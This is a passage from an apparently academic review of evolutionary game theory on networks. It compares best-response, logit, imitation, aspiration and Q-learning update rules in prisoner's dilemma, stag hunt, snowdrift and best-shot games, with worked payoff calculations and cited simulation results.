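"Expected payoff" and similar terms have three different meanings in this field. In the rules above, the expected payoff is what the player would earn from another action if the neighbours kept their current actions. The player does not predict anything or average over possibilities.

A player can also form expectations from past play. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, players give the best response to their opponents' whole record so far. Suppose a stag hunter's only partner hunted the stag in seven of the last ten rounds but chased a hare in the most recent one. Under myopic best response, the hunter chases a hare. Under fictitious play, the hunter assumes a 70 per cent chance that the partner will cooperate. Hunting the stag is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 and chasing a hare 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the hunter hunts the stag.

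Finally, an expectation can be an aspiration, meaning a payoff that the player hopes for. Vukov, Varga and colleagues (2015), in *Payoff components and their effects in a spatial three-strategy evolutionary social dilemma*, use the word in both senses in the same model. Their logit players compare the "expected payoff" of each strategy. One of these strategies is win-stay-lose-shift, whose users have a "payoff expectation level" of 0.5 and change their action whenever they earn less than that.

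In what follows, expectation has the first meaning only.

### One border, two comparisons

Amaral and Javarone use the same Fermi function, with K = 0.1, for imitators and logit players, and change only the payoff difference that goes into it. Imitators subtract their own payoff from a neighbour's, whereas logit players subtract it from what they would earn with the other action.

A straight border between cooperators and defectors on a four-neighbour lattice shows how much this matters. Let T = 1.02, S = 0 and K = 0.1. Each border cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector opposite has one and earns 1.02. When one of them revises, the two rules give:

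| Rule | Who revises | Payoffs compared | d | Probability of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, if the player has picked the neighbour across the border | Defector | 3 against 1.02 | 1.98 | Almost 1 |
| Imitation, if the player has picked the neighbour across the border | Cooperator | 1.02 against 3 | −1.98 | Almost 0 |
| Logit | Defector | 1 against 1.02 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Logit | Cooperator | 3.06 against 3 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

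An imitating defector picks the cooperator one time in four and then almost always copies it. The border cooperator almost never switches, so the border moves into the defectors' territory. Under the logit rule, both players are more likely to defect than to cooperate, though only slightly in the defector's case.

The imitating defector is wrong about the immediate effect of switching, which lowers its payoff by 0.02, to 1. It earns 3 only once the defectors on either side have switched too. The cluster grows because players make a switch that initially lowers their payoff, and their neighbours then do the same. Players who correctly calculate the payoff from switching, assuming nobody else does, have no reason to switch.

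Under the logit rule, being inside a cluster does not keep a player cooperating either. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours would gain 0.08 by defecting and does so with probability 0.69, which is higher than the probability for a cooperator at the cluster's border.

The same K also makes the logit players far noisier than the imitators. Their payoff differences are only 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 1.98 for the imitators, so they choose to cooperate or defect with nearly equal probability. Without noise, every logit player with at least one cooperating neighbour would defect.

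### A total for the whole network

Although logit players consider only their own payoffs, one number for the whole network determines what they do in the long run. To calculate it, give each pair of neighbours a value of

- 1 − T if both cooperate,
- −S if both defect, and
- 0 if one cooperates and the other defects,

and add up these values to get the total U.

When a defector with n cooperating neighbours switches to cooperation, its n mixed pairs become pairs of cooperators, which adds n(1 − T) to U. Its k − n pairs of defectors become mixed, which adds (k − n)S. The sum is g, the player's own gain from switching. U is therefore a potential, a function that changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever player switches. Szabó and Borsos show that every symmetric two-player, two-action game has one. Their values for the three kinds of pair are all higher by S than those used here,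 but this doesn't affect the changes in U because the number of pairs is fixed.

The potential gives the long-run behaviour in a few steps. Take two arrangements of the network, A and B, that differ in one player's action, and let d be U in B minus U in A. When this player revises, the probability of going from A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−d/K)), and the probability of going back is 1/(1 + exp(d/K)). The first is exp(d/K) times the second. Suppose the population spends time in each arrangement in proportion to

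exp(U/K)

The population then spends exp(d/K) times as long in B as in A, so it moves from A to B as often as from B to A. The same is true of every such pair of arrangements, so these proportions do not change. They make up the stationary distribution, which the population approaches from any starting point.

Szabó and Borsos credit Lawrence Blume with first describing this result. Physicists call the distribution the Boltzmann distribution, and *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that logit updating in a potential game is the same process as Glauber's model of magnets. The argument works on any network if players add up their payoffs and revise one at a time, since A and B must differ in only one action. Under the Metropolis rule, players always accept a gain and accept a loss with probability exp(−loss/K). This gives the same ratio between the two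 directions as the Fermi function, and therefore the same stationary distribution.

Imitation has no such balance, because a population that loses its last cooperator can never return to the arrangement it left.

### What the total predicts at low noise

When K is small, exp(U/K) is so much larger for the arrangement with the highest total U that the population spends nearly all its time in or near that arrangement. The signs of the pair values then determine the outcome for each game.

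| Game | Two cooperators | Two defectors | Mixed pair | Long-run outcome at low noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | Positive | Negative | 0 | All cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Negative | Positive | 0 | All defect |
| Stag hunt | Positive | Positive | 0 | All cooperate if 1 − T is greater than −S, all defect if it is smaller |
| Snowdrift game | Negative | Negative | 0 | As many mixed pairs as the network allows |

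In the stag hunt, the players settle on the risk-dominant action, which is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Against such a partner, cooperating earns (1 + S)/2 on average and defecting earns T/2. The risk-dominant action also takes over a well-mixed population when half of its members cooperate at the start. For the stag hunters from the table above, the two actions earn the same on average. When T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, 1 + S is 0.35, which is less than T, so logit players end up defecting. Under the replicator rule, the same game led to full cooperation on an eight-neighbour lattice.

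In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors on a four-neighbour lattice alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so half of the players cooperate whatever the values of T and S. In a well-mixed population of imitators, the share of cooperators would be S/(S + T − 1). Networks with triangles cannot have only mixed pairs, because two of the three players in a triangle must choose the same strategy. In a single triangle, these two cooperate if T − 1 is smaller than S and defect if it is larger. The chessboard pattern also requires low noise. Vukov and colleagues explain that above a critical noise level K, cooperators are equally common on both colours.

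The total U does not measure how well off the players are. Szabó and Borsos show this by comparing selfish players with "fraternal" ones, who share their earnings equally. Fraternal players would all cooperate whenever T + S is below 2. This condition holds throughout the prisoner's dilemma square, where selfish players all defect.

The long-run outcome can take a very long time to reach. In a stag hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.6 on a four-neighbour lattice, a pair of defectors is worth 0.6 and a pair of cooperators 0.5, so defection should win. But a player gains from cooperating if at least three neighbours cooperate, so a lone defector among cooperators switches back. Four defectors in a square keep defecting because each has only two cooperating neighbours. Without noise, however, they cannot spread along the square's straight sides. They spread only if other defectors are near enough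 that some cooperator has two defecting neighbours. Szabó and Borsos simulated this game without noise and got either widespread defection or nearly full cooperation, depending on the initial arrangement.

With noise, a population of cooperators will eventually leave this state, but this may take longer than a simulation runs. At K = 0.1, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators defects about twice in a billion revisions. Among 10,000 players, this happens about once in 50,000 Monte Carlo steps, and the defector nearly always switches back at its next revision. A run of 10,000 steps that starts with full cooperation would therefore show stable cooperation, even though defection overwhelmingly predominates in the stationary distribution.

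A game with a third strategy may have no potential. In rock-paper-scissors, players can return to their starting strategies through a series of switches that each benefit the player who switches, so no single total can rise with every switch. Vukov and colleagues added win-stay-lose-shift players to the prisoner's dilemma, and their game has a potential only if these players cooperate in the first round with probability one half. Even without a potential, the predicted boundaries were often accurate where only two strategies survived.

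### Indifference in the weak prisoner's dilemma

Setting S to 0, as in the weak prisoner's dilemma, is fairly harmless for imitation but not for expectation-based rules. A defector whose neighbours all defect earns 0 and would still earn 0 by cooperating. The payoff difference d is therefore 0, and the Fermi function gives a probability of one half at any noise level. As a result, logit players surrounded by defectors cooperate half the time, whereas a defecting imitator with the same neighbours would never cooperate.

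Amaral and Javarone's equation for a well-mixed population shows how much cooperation this produces. They use average payoffs, so a logit player's gain from cooperating is ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S, where ρ is the share of cooperators. The share stops changing when it equals the probability of choosing cooperation:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S]/K))

With T = 1.5 and K = 0.1, the solutions are:

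| S | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| −0.1 | 16% |
| −0.2 | 9% |
| −0.5 | Under 1% |

Imitators in a well-mixed population would all end up defecting in each of these games. A comparison that uses only the weak prisoner's dilemma will therefore make the logit rule look favourable to cooperation, although most of the effect disappears once cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting against one.

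Lower noise reduces this cooperation only slowly in a well-mixed population. With S = 0, the share of cooperators is still about 6 per cent when K is 0.01. On a lattice, some cooperation remains even as K approaches 0. When S is 0, pairs of defectors and mixed pairs are both worth 0, and only pairs of cooperators lower the total. The total is therefore highest whenever no two cooperators are neighbours, and most such arrangements contain some cooperators. With T = 1.5 and K = 0.1, players on a four-neighbour lattice cooperate half the time if all their neighbours defect, but less than 1 per cent of the time if even one neighbour cooperates. The remaining cooperators are scattered among defectors and mostly earn nothing, whereas in network reciprocity cooperators survive by clustering together.

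## Does cooperation survive when players follow expected payoffs?

Cooperation does not survive in the prisoner's dilemma under myopic best response. Defecting earns more against any combination of neighbours, so each player defects at the first revision, on any network. Noise allows a little cooperation when S is close to 0, because a player surrounded by defectors then earns almost as much by cooperating as by defecting. With K = 0.1 on a four-neighbour lattice, a player whose neighbours all defect cooperates with probability 0.12 if S is −0.05, 0.02 if S is −0.1 and 0.002 if S is −0.15. Amaral, Perc and colleagues (2017), in *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration*, found that some cooperation survived down to S of about −0.15, whatever the value of T. At lower values of S, nearly everybody defects.

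In the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, the best action depends on what the neighbours do, so the network could make a difference.

### Many networks, almost one outcome

Roca and colleagues simulated best response over the whole plane of games on a wide range of networks:

- lattices with four, six and eight neighbours per player
- random networks in which everybody has the same number of neighbours
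- random networks in which the number varies moderately
- small-world networks
- two kinds of scale-free network, in which a few hubs have far more neighbours than everybody else

When half of the players cooperated at the start, all these networks gave practically the same result as a well-mixed population, apart from small differences in the snowdrift game. Running the simulations ten times longer did not change this, nor did letting players revise their strategies less often or one at a time. Under the replicator rule, by contrast, an eight-neighbour lattice greatly increases cooperation in the stag hunt.

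This agreement between networks is partly due to the starting share. Well-mixed stag hunters all end up cooperating if the initial share of cooperators is above x_e. On a lattice, best responders end up cooperating when x_e is below one half, including from starting shares other than one half. The two conditions therefore coincide only when half of the players cooperate at the start.

Roca and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with one third and two thirds of the players cooperating at the start. For four stag hunts, the outcomes in a well-mixed population and on a four-neighbour lattice are:

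| T | S | x_e | Well-mixed, from one third | Well-mixed, from two thirds | Lattice, from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.29 | All cooperate | All cooperate | All cooperate |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.44 | All defect | All cooperate | All cooperate |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.55 | All defect | All cooperate | All defect |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.80 | All defect | All defect | All defect |

When one third of players cooperate at the start, the cooperative part of the stag hunt square is about twice as large on the lattice as in a well-mixed population. When two thirds do, the lattice reduces cooperation by the same amount. Lattices therefore favor whichever action starts in the minority. The starting share still matters if almost everybody begins with the same action, which is how Szabó and Borsos could get nearly full cooperation in the third of these games.

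Random and scale-free networks shifted the outcome in the same direction as lattices, but by less. The shift was larger on scale-free networks than on random ones. Roca and colleagues had no firm explanation for this but suggested that weak correlations might develop between distant players.

### How a border moves

On lattices, the borders between clusters explain the result. In the stag hunt, a player gains from cooperating if the share of cooperating neighbours is above x_e. That share depends on the shape of the border at the player's position, including whether there is a kink, where a straight border shifts by one row.

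| Player's position | Cooperating neighbours out of 4 | Cooperating neighbours out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector on a straight border | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperator on a straight border | 3 | 5 |
| Defector or cooperator at a kink | 2 | 4 |
| Defector on a diagonal border | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperator on a diagonal border | 2 | 5 |

At a kink, half of a player's neighbours cooperate. If x_e is below one half, the defector there switches to cooperation. This moves the kink one place along the row, where the next defector also switches, and so on until the whole row cooperates. If x_e is above one half, the cooperator at the kink defects and the kink moves the other way.

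Cooperation is the risk-dominant action when x_e is below one half, or equivalently when S > T − 1. Szabó and Szolnoki (2012) derived this border for the four-neighbour lattice in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*. They point out that a player at a kink faces two cooperators and two defectors, so the decision is the same as against one partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

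A straight border with no kink is harder to move. With eight neighbours, it advances only if x_e is below 3/8 (equivalently, S > 3(T − 1)/5) and retreats only if x_e is above 5/8. Diagonal borders have the same limits. In the earlier game with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, both kinds of border therefore retreat, although the replicator rule led to full cooperation. An octagonal cluster of cooperators has only straight and diagonal sides, so it can stop growing when x_e is between 3/8 and 1/2, even though cooperation is risk-dominant.

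Roca and colleagues observed this in a stag hunt with T = 0.2 and S = −0.6, where x_e is 0.43. They started with a third of the players cooperating on a 100 × 100 lattice. Isolated cooperators soon disappeared, but a few denser clusters survived and grew along their kinked sides. In some runs the clusters took over the lattice, and in others they stopped growing and left a mixed population. Mixed outcomes became negligible on larger lattices, but they could still matter in groups of realistic size. Mixed outcomes don't occur with four neighbours, because diagonal borders then move under the same condition as kinks.

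Roca and colleagues conclude that networks may matter less in economic life than imitation models suggest, since a more intelligent rule removes most of the networks' effect. This assumes that people behave more like best responders than like imitators, and simulations cannot establish that they do.

### Steps in the snowdrift game

Snowdrift players also compare the share of cooperating neighbours with x_e, but they cooperate when the share is lower. Many studies vary the game with a single number, r = c/(2b − c), where getting home adds b to a driver's payoff and clearing the snow subtracts c. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give the equilibrium share of cooperators in a well-mixed population as 1 − r. On the common scale, T is 1 + r and S is 1 − r. For the two drivers, r is one half.

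Putting these payoffs into the formula for the gain from cooperating gives

g = −nr + (k − n)(1 − r) = k(1 − r) − n

A player therefore cooperates if n/k, the share of cooperating neighbours, is below 1 − r.

Since n is a whole number, small changes in r often don't affect a player's decision. With four neighbours, the threshold k(1 − r) is 2.8 when r is 0.3 and 2.2 when r is 0.45. In both cases, a player cooperates if no more than two neighbours cooperate and defects if three or more do. The decision changes only when r passes 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, or, with eight neighbours, a multiple of 1/8. Cooperation on a lattice therefore falls in steps as r increases, rather than declining smoothly as it does in a well-mixed population.

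Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, found these steps in simulations with 10,000 players on a square lattice. Their players switched only if the other action would earn more. With eight neighbours, the shares of cooperators were:

| r | Well-mixed population | Best response on the lattice | Range for regular repeating patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | About 70% | 67–80% |
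| 0.8 | 20% | About 30% | 22–33% |

The last column comes from filling the lattice with small repeating blocks in which nobody gains by switching. If r is between 7/8 and 1, for example, no cooperator can have a cooperating neighbour, and every defector must have at least one. The sparsest arrangement has one cooperator in the middle of each three-by-three block and the densest has one in each two-by-two block, so the share of cooperators is between 11 and 25 per cent. The simulated patterns were much more irregular than these blocks, but their shares of cooperators stayed within the calculated ranges.

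Wider limits follow without any geometry. When nobody wants to switch, at most a share 1 − r of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, and at least a share 1 − r of a defector's neighbours do. If F is the share of cooperators in the population, averaging over all the players' neighbourhoods must also give F. The lowest possible F therefore satisfies F = (1 − F)(1 − r), and the highest satisfies F = F(1 − r) + (1 − F), so

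(1 − r)/(2 − r) ≤ F ≤ 1/(1 + r)

For the drivers, this means that between one third and two thirds of them shovel.

Cooperation survives for every r below 1. S is positive in that range, so a defector whose neighbours all defect gains by cooperating. Under the replicator rule, however, cooperators on the lattice die out before r reaches 1.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues found the reverse of what Hauert and Doebeli had found with the replicator rule. Roca and colleagues reproduced both sets of results and extended them to the whole snowdrift square. Averaged over the square, cooperation under best response was the same as in a well-mixed population, but under the replicator rule it was lower. A study of only low r or only high r could therefore reach either conclusion about the effect of space.

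### Chessboards

On a four-neighbour lattice, the chessboard pattern described earlier has two versions, with cooperators on either the white or the black squares. From a random start, patches of both form. Where two patches meet, some players have both cooperators and defectors as neighbours, but nobody gains by switching strategy alone. If players never accept a loss, as in Sysi-Aho and colleagues' simulations, the patches stay as they are.

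*Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* tests this with the drivers' payoffs, T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, on a lattice of 16 million players. The pattern soon froze when players could not make losing moves. Under the logit rule with K = 0.25, occasional losing moves shifted the borders between patches, so larger patches absorbed smaller ones. The gap between the average payoff and that of a perfect chessboard shrank in proportion to one over the square root of time.

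This probably explains why two studies of the same game on the same lattice got different curves. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found steps with both four and eight neighbours. Amaral and colleagues, whose players occasionally made losing moves, found that half the players cooperated almost everywhere in the snowdrift square.

In a game that pays 1 for choosing opposite actions and 0 for choosing the same one, noise destroys the chessboard pattern when K exceeds 1/ln(1 + √2), or about 1.13. The drivers gain or lose exactly half as much by switching, so their threshold is half that, about 0.57.

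The chessboard pattern is quite unlike network reciprocity because each cooperator has only defecting neighbours and earns much less than they do. In the drivers' game, the cooperators earn 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the defectors earn 4 × 1.5 = 6. The average is 4, the same as if everybody shovelled.

A population earns more on a chessboard than under full cooperation only if T + S is above 2, because a cooperator and a defector together earn T + S, while two cooperators earn 2. One of Amaral and colleagues' illustrations, with T = 1.2 and S = 0.5, therefore contradicts their suggestion that the logit rule leads the population to the highest total payoff it can attain. The players on the chessboard earn 3.4 on average, but they would earn 4 under full cooperation.

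### What triangles do to the pattern

Amaral and colleagues also ran the snowdrift game on a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours and the links form triangles. At least one link in each triangle must join two players with the same action. Physicists call such links frustrated. Each link belongs to two triangles, so at least a third of all links are frustrated.

The best the players can do is a honeycomb. A third of them sit at the centres of hexagons, and all six of their neighbours do the opposite of what they do. The other two thirds sit on the hexagons' edges, with three neighbours who do the same as they do and three who do the opposite. For these players,

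g = 3(1 − T) + 3S

which is positive if S > T − 1. Cooperators then occupy the edges and make up two thirds of the population. If S < T − 1, defectors occupy the edges and only a third of the players cooperate. In the simulations, the shares were about 65 and 35 per cent, with a sharp change where S = T − 1. About 35 per cent of links were frustrated under the logit rule, close to the minimum, compared with about 60 per cent under pairwise imitation, which keeps cooperators in clusters.

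Removing one diagonal direction of links turns the triangular lattice into a square one. Amaral and colleagues removed these links gradually, deleting those of a randomly chosen fraction of players. The sharp change at S = T − 1 vanished as soon as they had deleted a few. Adding a few diagonals to a square lattice stopped the chessboard pattern from extending across the whole lattice. Between these extremes, cooperation declined more gradually as r increased. Real social networks contain triangles but are rarely as regular as these lattices, so they are unlikely to show either the sharp change or the chessboard in its pure form.

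### Two neighbours who revise together

Best responders ignore what their choice does to their neighbours. *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games* introduces a rule under which players take one neighbour into account, called pairwise collective updating:

1. Pick two neighbouring players at random.
2. Draw a new action at random for each of them. This can produce any of the four combinations, including the present one.
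3. Add up the payoffs both players get from all their neighbours, and work out how the sum would change with the new actions if everybody else stayed the same.
4. Let both players adopt the new actions with the probability that the Fermi function gives for this change.

Suppose everybody on a four-neighbour lattice cooperates and one member of a neighbouring pair considers defecting. This player would gain 4T − 4, but the partner would lose 1 − S, so their joint payoff would change by 4T + S − 5. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, where S = 0, the pair gains only if T is above 5/4, whereas a player who revises alone gains if T is above 1.

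Now suppose everybody defects. A player who switches to cooperation earns 4S and gives the partner T, so the pair gains if T + 4S > 0, or b/c > 4 in terms of benefits and costs. The threshold is 4 because the cooperator loses c for each of four neighbours, but the pair counts only the benefit to one of them. The flatmates' b/c is 3, so they would still not clean the kitchen. Death-birth updating has the same threshold under weak selection on a network with four neighbours per player.

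Simulations with K = 0.25 give the following comparison:

| Rule | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Where a chessboard forms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise imitation | All cooperate below T = 0.94, and all defect above T = 1.07 | Nowhere |
| Myopic updating (logit rule) | Cooperation drops near T = 1 and levels off at 23% | In the snowdrift game |
| Pairwise collective updating | Most cooperate at low T, and about half at high T, in a chessboard pattern above T = 1.41 | In the snowdrift game and much of the prisoner's dilemma |

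The 23 per cent under myopic updating comes from players being indifferent at S = 0. Under pairwise collective updating, cooperation extends well into the prisoner's dilemma square, and it also increases more in the stag hunt than under either of the other rules. The collective rule's chessboard patterns grow even without moves that lower the pair's joint payoff, because two players can change places at a border where a single player would be stuck.

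Players who take one neighbour's payoff into account can still settle on an outcome that is worse for the population as a whole. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, as noise approaches zero, full cooperation gives way to a chessboard of cooperators and defectors when T rises past 5/4. At T = 1.5, the chessboard's cooperators earn nothing and its defectors earn 6, for an average of 3, whereas everyone would earn 4 under full cooperation. The cooperators don't switch because defecting would lower a partner's payoff by 1.5 without raising their own.

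### When one contributor is enough

In the games so far, players add up payoffs from separate encounters with each neighbour. In the best-shot game, each player instead gets a single payoff that depends on their own choice and those of all their neighbours. For example, suppose each player can buy a ladder and lend it to the people next door. A player with access to a ladder gets a benefit of 1, and access to more ladders adds nothing. A ladder costs c, which is between 0 and 1, so a buyer always earns 1 − c. A player who doesn't buy earns 1 if at least one neighbour has bought a ladder and 0 otherwise.

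Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, compared best response with proportional imitation, which is the replicator rule under another name. Buyers are the cooperators here. Any defector next to a cooperator earns 1, more than the cooperator's 1 − c, so defectors never copy cooperators. Cooperators who pick a defecting neighbour copy it with probability c, the difference between their payoffs. If everybody interacts with average neighbours, the share of cooperators ρ changes at a rate proportional to

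−cρ(1 − ρ)

This is negative unless everybody already cooperates. The population ends up with no ladders and everybody earns 0, although any player could earn 1 − c by buying one. Full defection is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a state in which nobody can gain by switching alone.

Mistakes can reverse this result. Suppose that, with probability ε, players copy a neighbour who earns no more than they do. Defectors then copy cooperators with probability ε, and cooperators copy defectors with probability c. If ε is larger than c, everybody ends up cooperating, which isn't an equilibrium either, because each player could then free-ride on the others' cooperation.

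Under best response, players buy a ladder only if none of their neighbours has one. In a population where each player has k average neighbours, the share of cooperators settles where

(1 − ρ)^k = ρ

Cimini's formulas predict that about 28 per cent of players buy a ladder when each has four neighbours and 19 per cent when each has eight. Fewer people need to buy one when they have more neighbours to borrow from. Simulations on networks gave slightly higher shares but confirmed that best response always reached an equilibrium. Every defector in such an equilibrium has a cooperating neighbour and earns 1, so the average payoff is 1 − cρ, where c is the cost of a ladder and ρ is the share of players who buy one. This is higher than the 1 − c everybody earns under full cooperation. If c is 0.5 and 28 per cent buy a ladder, the average is 0.86 instead of 0.5.

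According to Cimini, imitation fails because players copy a choice that is right for a neighbour but wrong for themselves. For example, a defector doesn't need a ladder if he can borrow his neighbour's. If the neighbour copies him and gets rid of the ladder, both may have none.

The problem doesn't arise in coordination games, where players do best by doing what their neighbours do. Cimini studied one in which cooperators lose c and gain α for each cooperating neighbour, while defectors get 0. Imitation led to full cooperation if α times the initial average number of cooperating neighbours exceeded c, and to full defection if it was less than c. Both states are equilibria when every player has enough neighbours. Best response gave much the same result, except that mixed populations could also persist near the threshold. The choice between imitation and best response therefore matters most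 in games like the snowdrift and best-shot games, where neighbours do best by acting differently from each other.

### Adding quasi-cooperators

Two studies add a third strategy, and they come to opposite conclusions about whether space helps cooperation under best response. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), in *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma*, add quasi-cooperators to a prisoner's dilemma. Quasi-cooperators put in less effort than cooperators and are better protected against defectors. In the main example, a player earns the following against each kind of opponent, with b between 1 and 2:

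| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a quasi-cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Quasi-cooperator | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Defector | b | b − 0.7 | 0 |

Cooperators and defectors still play a prisoner's dilemma, but when b is above 1.2, quasi-cooperators and defectors play a snowdrift game. A defector then earns more than 0.5 against a quasi-cooperator, and the quasi-cooperator earns 0.1, which is more than the 0 from mutual defection.

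Lee and colleagues compared three set-ups. In a well-mixed population of imitators, quasi-cooperators could survive against defectors. When imitators played on a four-neighbour lattice, defection took over in many games where quasi-cooperators had survived in the well-mixed population. When the players on the lattice used the noisy version of best response, all three strategies survived over the whole range of b.

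A scan of 14,641 payoff combinations confirmed that the lattice usually harms imitators in this game, especially when defectors and quasi-cooperators play a snowdrift game. But when quasi-cooperators had strong protection against defectors, they took over in more games on the lattice than in a well-mixed population.

Lee and colleagues conclude that best response restores the benefit of space, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of space. Their best responders all played on a lattice and their well-mixed players all imitated, so the rule alone could explain the better result. Survival is also a weak test for a noisy rule that can introduce new strategies. With K = 0.5, as in these simulations, a defector surrounded by defectors would lose 0.4 by switching to full cooperation, but still switches with probability 0.31 when considering it. Lee and colleagues left best response out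 of their large scan because all three strategies are always present under that rule. The strategies' shares are more informative than their survival, and the defectors' share did fall in the main example.

### Adding a way out

Takesue gives snowdrift players a third option, an individual solution. For example, a driver might call a taxi instead of shovelling or waiting for the other driver to shovel. Getting home is worth b, and clearing the drift takes 2c of effort, which two cooperators share. The taxi costs c_I, which is between c and 2c, and benefits only the driver who calls it.

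A cooperator therefore earns b − c with another cooperator and b − 2c with anybody else. A defector earns b with a cooperator and 0 otherwise, and the taxi user always earns b − c_I. On a four-neighbour lattice, the totals depend only on the number of cooperating neighbours n:

| Strategy | No cooperating neighbour | One | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 4b − 8c | 4b − 7c | 4b − 8c + nc |
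| Defection | 0 | b | nb |
| Individual solution | 4b − 4c_I | 4b − 4c_I | 4b − 4c_I |

With no cooperating neighbour, the individual solution is best, because c_I is less than 2c. If everybody takes a taxi, nobody has a reason to stop. For cooperation to spread, a player with a single cooperating neighbour must prefer to cooperate as well. Cooperation beats defection there if 4b − 7c > b, or

b > 7c/3

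It beats the individual solution if 4b − 7c > 4b − 4c_I, or

c_I > 7c/4

Each additional cooperating neighbour raises the payoff of cooperation relative to the individual solution by c, so if cooperation has the higher payoff with one cooperating neighbour, it also does with more. Defection can then return too, because a player surrounded by cooperators earns most by defecting.

The same calculation for k neighbours gives b > (2k − 1)c/(k − 1) and c_I > (2k − 1)c/k. With c = 1, the thresholds are:

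| Neighbours | Getting home must be worth more than | The taxi must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

With few neighbours, a single cooperator makes up a larger share of the neighbourhood, which makes both cooperating and free-riding more attractive. Small neighbourhoods therefore let cooperation compete with a cheaper taxi, but only if getting home is worth more.

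In simulations without noise, cooperation appeared close to these thresholds, including on small-world networks. But the argument ignores how the neighbours' own choices change, and it fails in two cases. In a well-mixed population, cooperation appeared even when the taxi was cheaper than the formula requires. On the four-neighbour lattice, the taxi threshold stopped being reliable once b exceeded 3c, because cooperation then also beats defection for a player with two cooperating neighbours, and clusters can survive without meeting the condition for one cooperating neighbour.

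Cooperation appeared at lower values of b, and often reached higher levels, when players had eight neighbours or the population was well mixed than when players had two or four neighbours. Small neighbourhoods often narrow the range of payoffs at which cooperators can survive under best response, whereas an earlier study of the same game found that networks widened this range under imitation.

If getting home is valuable enough, the individual solution nearly disappears from the square lattice. A taxi user there needs four defecting neighbours, since a single cooperating neighbour makes cooperation the better choice. Each of these defectors can have up to three cooperating neighbours. A defector with three prefers to cooperate if 4b − 5c > 3b, so when b is above 5c, it switches and the taxi user no longer has four defecting neighbours. With eight neighbours, the threshold is 2.6c. On a ring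 where everybody has two neighbours, taxi users persisted even at high b, because a single mutation easily disrupts adjacent cooperators there.

The games differ in the best reply when no neighbour cooperates. In Lee and colleagues' game, the best reply to four defectors is quasi-cooperation, which earns 0.4 while defection earns 0, so a population of defectors cannot last under best response. In Takesue's game, the best reply to four defectors is to take a taxi, and so is the best reply to four taxi users. This individual solution resembles hunting hares in the stag hunt. It is safe whatever the neighbours do, and a population that has settled on it stays there unless enough players deviate together by chance.

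## Does it matter whether players look at others' payoffs or only their own?

Unlike myopic best response, aspiration rules and reinforcement learning don't require players to know the game's payoffs. Players try an action, see what they earn, and then keep the action or change it.

In imitation models, network reciprocity works because players see that clustered cooperators earn more and copy them. Players who see only their own payoffs can't make that comparison. The network makes little difference to players who follow aspiration rules, but whether it matters to reinforcement learners depends on what else they can see.

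### Judging a payoff by an aspiration

Under an aspiration rule, a player has an aspiration level A and changes action with probability

1 / (1 + exp((payoff − A)/K))

This is the Fermi function again, with d equal to the shortfall A − payoff. A player who earns exactly A switches strategy half the time.

With the flatmates' payoffs, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, on a four-neighbour lattice with A = 2 and K = 0.5, an aspiration player who defects and has one cooperating neighbour earns 1.5. This is 0.5 below the player's aspiration, so the player switches to cooperation with probability 0.73. Cooperating against the same neighbours earns −0.5. A logit player compares the two payoffs before choosing and switches with probability 0.02. The aspiration player learns the payoff from cooperating only after switching, and then almost certainly switches back at the next revision.

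Without noise, the rule becomes win-stay-lose-shift. If two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma and both have an aspiration between 0 and 1, each keeps their action after earning 1 or T and changes it after earning 0 or S. Each therefore cooperates if both chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one of two cooperators defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again.

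### Learning from past payoffs

Reinforcement learners also use payoffs from earlier rounds. In the Bush–Mosteller model, which dates from the 1950s, a player cooperates with some probability. The player becomes more likely to repeat the latest action if the payoff was above the aspiration level, and less likely if it was below.

Q-learning, the usual method in recent lattice studies, has no aspiration level. The player keeps a table with a value for each action in each state, where the state is whatever the player observes before choosing. The player usually takes the action with the higher value but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. After the round, the player updates the value of the action taken:

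new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the next state)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count.

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. The state is the number of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round, and the payoff is the average over the neighbours. Suppose a player with four neighbours saw two of them cooperate, and in this state values cooperation at 4 and defection at 4.1. The player would normally defect but happens to explore and cooperates. Three neighbours cooperate this time, so the payoff is (3 − 0.1)/4 = 0.725. If the best value in the state with three cooperating neighbours is 5, the new value of cooperation is

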